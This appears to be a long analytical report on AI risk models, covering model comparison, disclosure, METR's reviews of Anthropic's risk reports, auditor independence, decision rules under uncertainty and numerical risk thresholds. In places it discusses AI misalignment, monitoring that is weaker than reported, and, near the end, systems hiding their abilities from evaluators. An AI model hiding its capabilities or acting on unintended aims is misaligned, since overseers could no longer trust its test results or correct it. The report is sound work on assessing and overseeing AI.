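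Conversely, two models can give the same total but favor different policies, so an analyst who compared only the totals would miss the disagreement. In the toy model of cybercrime, twenty clumsy attempts a year and two expert attempts both gave an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose that police could prevent one attempt a year, or that companies could improve their backups and cut the damage from each attack by 20 percent. Preventing one attempt would reduce losses by 5 percent if the attackers were clumsy and by 50 percent if they were experts, so backups would be better in the first case and policing in the second.

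ASSURANCE partly supports the idea that rankings are more robust than numbers. Lauridsen and colleagues found that the six probabilistic teams largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. In the second round, all six ranked a ship coming loose from its unloading arm as most likely, and four ranked the truck tank bursting as least likely. They agreed less about the middle of the list, and between them they put four different accidents second.

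The seventh team ranked the accidents very differently, putting the ship coming loose among the least likely and the bursting truck tank among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that its method counted safety barriers without considering how often each one fails. That is a good reason to prefer the other six rankings, but it also means the consensus held only among teams that used the same general approach.

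### What a fair comparison would need

The workshop report describes no such exercise. Jackson and colleagues compare the methods behind SaferAI's scenario models and the Bayesian network for setting thresholds, but they report no case in which both were run on the same scenario. SaferAI's ransomware study came closer, because human experts and a language model estimated the same quantities. However, both sets of estimates went through the same risk model, so the study could not reveal an error in the risk model's structure.

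A fair comparison would start with a precise scenario. "A major ransomware attack" would probably be too vague, like "catastrophic rupture", so the organisers would need to specify the attackers, the victims, the period, the AI system and what counts as damage. The teams would also need to produce the same output, instead of dollar losses from SaferAI and labels from the Bayesian network. Both could estimate the probability that losses in a given year exceed $1 billion, though SaferAI would first have to simulate chance events.

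The ASSURANCE results suggest running the exercise twice. In the first round, each team would choose its own data and experts and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. In the second, all the teams would use the same inputs, so that any remaining differences would come from the models' structure. Climate-economy modellers also use diagnostic indicators to measure how each model responds to a standard change, such as the same carbon tax. Organisers could do the same for cybercrime by doubling the chance of success at one stage of the attack and comparing how much losses rise in each model. Each team should list its data sources, experts and language models so that others can tell whether agreement came from a shared source.

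ASSURANCE took three years. A comparison of AI risk models that took as long would end with estimates for systems that few people still used, so the organisers would do better to start with one narrow scenario and repeat the exercise as AI systems change.

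## Disclosure and outside review

Comparing risk models is informative only if each team can see how the others built theirs, and modellers usually don't have to show them. In *Mathematical models*, Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore (2024) point out that modelling has no agreed standards and no discipline to oversee it, so developers know far more about a model's weaknesses than its users do. They cite a survey of 283 modellers. Its organisers warned that users can miss a model's omissions and subjective choices and then rely on it too much.

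### What a stranger needs to see

Disclosure should start with the model's code and data. An outside reader found the nine-month error in the *AI 2027* forecast by reading the published code, and critics could trace a fault in the climate damage function to Uzbekistan's data because they had the dataset. Reviewers also need to know the source of each assumption and how confident the modeller is in it. Without that information, a 2 percent chance of success estimated from thousands of recorded attempts looks the same in a spreadsheet as a 2 percent placeholder entered to get the program running.

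The versions the modeller rejected matter too. Suppose half of all defensible versions of a model put a risk below a legal limit. A version picked at random has a 50 percent chance of doing so. If the modeller tries ten independent versions and publishes the lowest estimate, the chance rises to 99.9 percent, and readers couldn't tell from the published version that it had been selected this way. Experimenters can reduce such selection by registering their analysis in advance, but Saltelli and colleagues say the registration of modelling studies is still a long way off.

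A reviewer should know who paid for the model and who gains from a low or high estimate. A conflict of interest suggests where to look for errors first, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### ODD, NUSAP and sensitivity auditing

The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues published the ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) protocol in 2006 so that other people could rebuild an agent-based model from its written description. The overview gives the model's purpose, its actors and the order of events. The design concepts cover what the actors can sense or learn and which processes are random. The details include starting values, outside data and every equation.

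The order of events in a simulation can decide the result. Suppose one firm uses AI, another doesn't, and each copies the other. If they act at the same time, they swap choices forever. If the first firm moves before the second, neither ends up using AI, and if the second moves first, both do. Yuan and colleagues' insurance simulation would need an especially full description, including the instructions given to the language model and the formula by which insurance made adoption easier. Even a perfect ODD description would explain what a model does without showing whether the numbers in it are any good.

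NUSAP, which the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990, is named for the five things to report about each number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Pedigree is a score for how the number was produced, often from 0 for a crude guess to 4 for a well-tested measurement. Two inputs to the toy model of cybercrime might be reported like this.

| | Attempts | Success with AI |
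|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 20 | 2 |
| Unit | attempts per year | percent per attempt |
| Spread | 15 to 30 | 0.5 to 8 |
| Assessment | Probably low, because victims don't report every attempt | Range probably too narrow |
| Pedigree | 3 (several years of police records) | 1 (five experts' guesses) |

Analysts can plot each input's pedigree score against its sensitivity index and work first on inputs that are influential but poorly founded. A range that is too narrow makes an input look unimportant in a sensitivity analysis, but a low pedigree score gives readers a reason to distrust the range. This is only a partial remedy, because the score is itself a judgement, and a modeller who is too sure of a number will probably score its pedigree too high.

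Sensitivity auditing, proposed by Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, examines how people use a model as well as what is in it. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether anyone has narrowed the input ranges to make the answer look more certain or widened them to make regulation look premature. The auditor also checks that the calculations are correct and that the model addresses the right question. The race model by Han and colleagues, for example, ignores harm to anyone but the developers. A sensitivity index would not reveal that choice, because it is not an input that anyone varies.

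In 2020, Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a manifesto in *Nature* on how models can serve society. They advised modellers to mind their assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. Hubris here means adding detail to make a model more realistic until the errors in all the estimated parameters outweigh the gain. The advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because an auditor would have to say how many parameters are too many before failing a model for hubris.

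### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida has put this kind of advice into practice for hurricane models. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the industry switched from averages of past claims to computer simulations that few outsiders could inspect. In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Insurers seeking state approval for home insurance premiums must base their expected hurricane losses on a model the commission has accepted.

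A model has to meet all of the commission's standards, which cover meteorology, statistics, building damage, actuarial work and software. Modellers compare their results with insured losses from past storms and run a set of hypothetical storms that the commission prescribes. A team of specialists then visits the company to examine code and data that the company won't publish, and the commission can discuss trade secrets in closed session. The state also paid a group of universities to build a public model, which gives regulators a second estimate that no vendor controls.

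The reviewers can test the model's treatment of wind and damage against past storms, but a century of records provides little evidence about a loss expected once in 250 years. For that estimate, they mostly have to judge the method.

The standards also tie storm frequencies to the historical record since 1900. In 2006 the modelling company RMS adopted a five-year outlook, based on the judgement of four hurricane scientists, that raised expected losses in Florida and nearby states by about 40 percent. Florida would not accept the outlook for setting premiums, and no hurricane made landfall in the state from 2006 to 2015. The rule therefore spared homeowners an increase that those years would not have justified, but it would also have blocked the outlook if it had been correct. Reviewers of AI risk models have no such record, so they would have to judge the experts' reasoning directly.

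### Independent challenge in banks

Banks also use models to estimate very rare losses. Five years without a default on 100 loans to highly rated governments would still be consistent with an annual default rate anywhere from zero to 0.6 percent, a range far too wide for pricing such loans.

In 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who did not build the model and can get it changed. The supervisors said this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers were to check whether the model's theory was sound, monitor its performance in use, and compare its output with outcomes where these existed. British supervisors introduced similar principles in 2024 that also make a named senior manager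 responsible for model risk.

Bank supervisors supplement review with limits on model outputs. In its 2017 reforms, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, put a floor of 0.05 percent on the annual default probability that a bank's model may assign to a company, however good the company's record. A regulator could do something similar for AI by requiring a minimum leak term, though someone would have to choose its value. The minimum would prevent developers from reporting a near-zero risk just by leaving out routes to harm.

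Independent review can also fail when competent reviewers have too little influence. In early 2012, JPMorgan's investment office adopted a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model, although it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. They had asked the office to automate the spreadsheets, but it never finished the work and kept using the model. The bank's investigation later found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made every change look half as large. The office lost about $6 billion that year.

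### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some AI developers now let outsiders review their risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on aims its developer did not intend. The section makes eight main claims, mostly in words such as "low" and "unlikely".

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

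Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the AI systems' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

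The reviewers assessed an argument that had no overall probability to recalculate. Their review showed that they agreed with the conclusion for a different reason, a difference that a comparison of totals could have hidden. The invented figures below show why the reason matters.

| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system attempts serious harm | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it is capable enough, if it tries | 50% | 0.5% |
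| Chance that safeguards then fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Risk once a system is certainly capable enough | 0.1% | 10% |

Two people could agree on the overall risk of today's system but disagree a hundredfold about the next one, because they assign different values to the factors that are multiplied to produce the estimate. Anyone reviewing a numerical risk model should therefore check each factor as well as the product.

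Verbal probabilities also make it hard to see how the evidence adds up. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its systems have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and supports this with four narrower claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and each line of evidence cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. If the four lines are independent, the probability falls to about 1 percent, but if all four rest on the same tests, it falls only to 25 percent. A reviewer who finds every line persuasive may therefore still not know whether "very unlikely" follows.

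A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), did involve a number. Published in November, it drew on a private version of the report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher value plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. Readers of the public version could have told whether the speedup was closer to 1.97 or 1.3 if it had stated a spread, as NUSAP requires.

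Outsiders can't fully check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust.

Reviews can also lead developers to revise their reports. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Alongside the original review, METR published an updated one covering the revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

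### The White House timetable

Outside review will soon be more common. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

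These commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of them mentions risk models, and "model safety" in the announcement means the safety of AI models. A company could therefore meet every deadline without its auditor examining any estimate of probability or harm.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI risk. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can check accounts against accounting rules, but auditors of AI risk have no equivalent rules. This lack of standard claims and methods is a good reason to publish risk models, because even a poor model contains claims specific enough to criticise. It is a weaker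 reason to delay giving outside reviewers access, since METR's reviewers learned things from private evidence that the public reports did not convey.

### Openness and misuse

A detailed model of a biological or cyber attack could help an attacker, because it shows which steps are hardest and where AI helps most. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) gives this as one reason for not publishing everything, along with commercial secrecy, and says it has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Unlike withholding attack steps, which protects the public, keeping computing budgets secret mainly protects the company. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment removed information that could accelerate other AI developers, which may protect both the public and the company. The two reasons should be considered separately, because a developer that alone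 decides what to withhold can easily cite public safety when its real reason is commercial.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure. The public would see a risk model's broad findings, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and parameter values, depending on their clearance and legal mandate. The participants were less clear about the model's structure. They listed it among the details to restrict, but also thought it was more useful to share than parameter values. An outsider who sees only the structure can notice a missing route to harm or a false assumption of independence. Reviewers also need the parameter values to find a mistyped number or an implausible success rate, so somebody outside the company has to see them.

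They also proposed a log that records the evidence behind each assumption and the modeller's confidence in it. New information, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, a new type of attack or a capability test result, would trigger a revision. In the toy model, the entry for the 2 percent success rate might cite five experts, state low confidence and require a new estimate whenever an uplift trial produces results. Triggers suit AI better than an annual review, which may come too late or when nothing has changed. But the developer holds much of the relevant information, such as records of how criminals use its AI system, and may be slow to look for bad news. A deadline for each review would limit the delay.

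Developers may also keep quiet about a scenario because publishing it before a fix exists could expose them to lawsuits. Workshop participants proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for disclosures made in good faith. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that people in aviation don't have to report to their own regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI version would need similar limits so that a company couldn't disclose a danger, do nothing about it and still be protected.

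### Who chooses the auditor

Workshop participants agreed that no organisation should both help build a risk model and audit it. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company. But it still chooses them itself, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to review it favourably.

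Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning auditors at random, and there is good evidence for this from another field. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, one group of factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. Auditors in the second group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The full scheme can't be copied for AI catastrophes, because nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe to find out which auditor was too lenient, as someone can by measuring a chimney's emissions again.

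A central body could instead compare many independent risk models and report on all of them, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Workshop participants saw the appeal but worried about political pressure. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but the charts stayed in the full report. Jackson and colleagues say the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections, but its record is mixed. Its early projections of sea level rise were too low, and its 1990 report projected faster warming than followed. AI companies and the governments that host them would have strong reasons to push for low risk estimates. Keeping them out would reduce the pressure, but the body could also lose their trust and access to their data.

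People may keep using a model even after an honest review finds it unreliable. Saltelli and colleagues retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a weather officer in the US Army Air Corps during the Second World War. Statisticians there found that the month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

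## What decisions an unvalidated model can support

A risk model can be badly wrong about the size of a risk and still help someone choose between two safeguards, but using the same model as proof that an AI system is safe would be dangerous. To judge whether a model is adequate for its purpose, an official therefore has to work out how much the decision depends on the estimated size of the risk.

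### Five uses, from least to most demanding

| Use | What the decision needs | Errors that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps in knowledge | The steps to harm and the links between them, without numbers | Missing steps |
| Directing research | Rough ranges for the inputs | Ranges that are too narrow |
| Ranking safeguards | Only their order | Errors that favour one safeguard over another |
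| Setting a numerical risk limit | An upper bound on the risk at each level of AI capability | Anything that makes the estimate too low |
| Certifying that a system is safe | An upper bound that covers every route to harm | Missing routes and flaws in the argument itself |

Mapping the steps of a ransomware attack can reveal a lack of data on failed attempts, which is useful to know even if every number later added to the model is wrong. Ranking safeguards requires numbers, but the ranking can be correct even when those numbers have large errors.

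The last two uses are much harder. Jackson and colleagues say that setting or enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while a lower bound may be enough for prioritizing safeguards. Their workshop also suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some possible scenarios.

A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but never that it is safe enough. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of disaster a year. If a model of three attack routes gives 2 percent, the system is over the limit whatever the model leaves out, provided the figures for those three routes aren't too high. If the model gives 0.5 percent, the missing routes could still push the total above it.

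### One safeguard and a thousandfold range

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000 units. If p is the chance of the loss without the safeguard, the expected benefit is

0.5 × p × 1,000 = 500p

The safeguard is worth buying if p is above 0.2 percent. A second safeguard costs the same but cuts the chance by only a fifth, so its benefit is 200p.

| Chance of the loss | Benefit of halving it | Benefit of cutting it by a fifth |
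|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 |

If the models' estimates of p range from 0.01 to 10 percent, they don't settle whether to buy the first safeguard. But the first safeguard beats the second at every value of p, so an official who has to choose one of them doesn't need to know p.

This order depends on the two safeguards costing the same. If the second cost 0.2 units, it would be the better buy when p is between 0.1 and about 0.27 percent, and the first would be better above that. The order also depends on the two reductions, a half and a fifth, which are estimates. Nobody can observe p, but an uplift trial or a test on a practice network could check the reductions.

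### Looking for the conditions of failure

Robust decision making is a method for decisions under deep uncertainty, where the parties can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Analysts test a proposed policy against thousands of plausible futures without weighting them by probability. They then look for the conditions under which the policy fails, revise it to cope with them, and test it again.

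In the example, analysts might vary both p and the share of the risk that the first safeguard removes. The safeguard is worth its price only if the product of the two is at least 0.1 percent. If the share could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent, every run with p above 1 percent meets that threshold. Officials can then discuss whether p is plausibly below 1 percent, which is easier than agreeing on a single value for it.

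Water planners have used the method for real decisions. A study of the Colorado River tested the river's management against 23,508 futures. It found that supplies to the lower states were at risk if the river's long-term flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, report that saving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater were consistently effective.

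*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in Lima, Peru, that led to a large saving. The city's water utility was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, at a total cost of $2.7 billion. It had projected demand from recent trends and supply from the historical climate, although most of the glaciers that once fed the city's main river had disappeared and nobody knew whether rainfall would rise or fall.

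The team found that the utility didn't need all the projects to provide a reliable supply and could save 25 percent of the investment, or more than $600 million. It also found that the planned projects would not be enough in some futures, which turned the utility's attention to managing demand. The resulting plan had some projects worth starting in any case and others that the utility would build only if river flows, demand or problems with earlier projects made them necessary.

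The saving is measured against the utility's own plan, and no one will know for decades whether supplies stay reliable. The team was unsure about future rainfall, but it also had a working model of the rivers and reservoirs and knew that a reservoir would store water.

### Regret and the value of information

Minimax regret is a simpler rule that also needs no probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the same future, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule favours buying the first safeguard, because buying it leads to a regret of at most 0.95 units, when p is 0.01 percent, while not buying it leads to a regret of up to 49 units, when p is 10 percent.

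The rule's weakness is that it uses only the highest and lowest estimates, which are often the least reliable. If the highest estimate were below 0.39 percent, the rule would favour not buying. One modeller with an extreme view can therefore determine whether the rule favours buying.

Weighting the models by their credibility reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the only candidate estimates are 0.01 and 10 percent, an official who gives the higher one even a 2 percent chance of being right should buy the safeguard, because it costs so little compared with the loss. The same arithmetic could justify almost any precaution if someone proposed a large enough loss, so officials still need a reason to take the pessimistic model seriously.

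The value of information is the most that a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Suppose the official thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true value is 10 percent and a four-in-five chance that it is 0.01 percent. Without more evidence, the official should buy the safeguard. A study that revealed the true value would save 0.95 units if that value were 0.01 percent, because the official would then skip the purchase. The study is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76 units. If the safeguard cost 20 units instead of 1, the official should not buy it without more evidence. The study would then be worth 0.2 × 30, or 6 units, because buying the safeguard would gain 30 units if the true value were 10 percent.

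Murray and colleagues recommend the experiments with the highest value of information, which they describe as those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. Those experiments are not always the most valuable, because research on an uncertain input is useful only if the result could change what someone does. Learning p exactly would remove a thousandfold uncertainty, but it would not help an official who has already decided to buy one of the two equally priced safeguards.

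### Can the approach work for AI?

Several people have proposed using these methods to govern AI. For example, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) proposes that policymakers should be able to act early and scale up their response, that rules should adapt quickly to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds should suit complex systems. Others have sketched an agent-based model of developers, users and regulators, which analysts would use to search for policies that hold up across many simulated futures.

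So far these are only proposals. Simulations can reveal only failures that their structure allows, and AI modellers have no equivalent of Lima's model of rivers and reservoirs. There may also be no robust policy if short and long AI timelines call for very different plans.

The plan with triggers is probably the most transferable part. A government could agree in advance to bring in a stronger safeguard if an uplift trial produced a certain result or if the number of incidents reached a certain level. It would not have to predict when that would happen, but it would have to choose triggers that come before the harm.

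### Numerical limits in other industries

AI developers already use triggers of this kind. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries use risk thresholds and whether the AI industry should use them too.

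In American aviation, failures that prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

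Regulators can apply such limits without observing the risk directly. Confirming the aviation limit at 95 percent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, so engineers have to calculate the risk of a new design. But they can test its parts and learn from a long record of accidents.

The limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Dutch nuclear regulators allow a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, and divide that probability by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Extended to a million deaths, the Dutch rule would allow a probability of only 1 in 10^15 per year, and no existing model of AI risk could support a claim that the probability is that low.

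### The case for a limit on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold deals directly with the harm society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. With a common unit such as expected deaths, regulators can also treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. A company that has to state its limit beforehand also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

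A dispute among physicists shows why that last point matters. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a team assessing a particle collider found that, under one set of assumptions, the chance of destroying the Earth was less than 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". With a world population of 6.5 billion, a 1 in 5,000 risk would mean 1.3 million expected deaths. After a critic pointed out problems with the analysis, the team changed the bound to 1 in 50,000 and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

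Even so, Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict rule. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. In the toy model of cybercrime, each extra percentage point in an attempt's chance of success adds $10 million to expected annual losses. If a regulator limits the increase from AI to $5 million, developers would have to add safeguards once AI raises the chance of success from 1 to 1.5 percent. But if criminals make forty attempts a year instead of twenty, expected losses at that threshold will already have risen by $10 million. So the regulator needs an upper bound on the number of attempts, not just a best guess.

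They also suggest comparing risk estimates directly with a limit, as long as crossing it doesn't automatically stop a release. The company might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Under such a rule, an estimate that is too high causes some delay, but one that is too low can still let a dangerous system through without extra checks.

A limit on the increase in risk also needs a baseline. If each company is allowed to include the AI systems it expects from competitors in the baseline, its own contribution will look small, and every company can justify a risky release by citing the systems it expects from the others.

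Later work, such as Jackson and colleagues' threshold network, has tried to turn these ideas into procedures. Murray and colleagues propose translating a general limit into a limit for each modelled scenario, which requires knowing how much of the total risk each scenario represents. If a scenario could represent anywhere from 3 to 30 percent of the total, its share of the limit is uncertain by a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet produce a figure for total risk.

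Companies have been slow to adopt numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0 percent on whether its risk tolerance was fully expressed in numbers, because the framework attached no probability to any specific risk.

### Tuning the model until it passes

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The limit stops companies from adjusting the standard afterwards, but they can still adjust the estimate.

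Small adjustments can be enough to bring a risk estimate under a limit. Suppose a model built in good faith multiplies five probabilities and gives a 3 percent risk, while the limit is 1 percent. Reducing each probability by a fifth multiplies the result by 0.8^5, or about 0.33, which lowers the risk to 0.98 percent. If experts disagree about each step by a factor of two, a reviewer would find it hard to object to any of the five changes. A company could also split one risk into several scenarios and keep each under the limit. US rocket launch regulators once had separate limits for explosions, toxic releases and blast waves, but replaced them with a single limit on the combined risk.

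Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, that companies involve outside assessors, and that different people estimate different steps. Someone who estimates only one step can't easily steer the overall estimate. But dividing the steps among assessors could accidentally make the overall estimate too low if the steps share a hidden cause, unless each assessor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

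Regulators could also require a company to register its risk model before testing a new AI system. Jackson and colleagues expect that thresholds registered in advance would need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. Simpler models would also help reviewers, because an adjustment is harder to hide in a model with five inputs than in one with fifty.

### When the argument is less certain than the number

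A company could follow all these rules honestly and still report a number that means very little. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

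where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The second term is then 1 in a million, so the reader should put the risk at just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine an argument, about 30 steps long, that a collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in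 the argument. Two other researchers noticed a gap in the collider's safety case after it had been running for five years, although their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

A flaw in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but when the estimate is 1 in a billion, almost any other answer is higher. Some may also object that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Their reply is less helpful for AI, because people have described plausible ways for AI to cause a disaster.

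The hardest term to estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it was for the colliders. For AI, readers would have to rely on their prior beliefs, which differ widely even among experts. The formula therefore can't be used to determine how large the risk is, but it does show when lowering an estimate further adds no useful information. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the point to court cases about risky experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. A judge would have no reason to treat that figure differently from 1 in 10^20.

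Suppose an AI developer reports a 1 in a million annual risk of catastrophe, and a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed and a 1 percent risk if it is. The reviewer's estimate is then about 0.1 percent. If the developer refines the model until it gives 1 in a billion, the reviewer's estimate hardly changes. A second argument that the risk is low, with its own 10 percent chance of being flawed, would reduce the estimate to about 0.01 percent if the flaws are independent and the risk is still 1 percent when both arguments fail.

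Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate. Any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and in that case cosmic rays would already have left similar black holes trapped inside the Earth without destroying it. Even if black holes neither evaporated nor kept a charge, the survival of certain dense stars ruled out a rapid disaster. An AI developer could similarly argue that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe and that safeguards would stop it if it could.

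Those two arguments are independent only if they don't rely on the same tests. Murray and colleagues warn that evaluators may fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, either because they don't try hard enough or because the system hides them. Every risk model that uses those test results would then underestimate the risk. Safeguards designed for the weaker system seen in testing could also fail.
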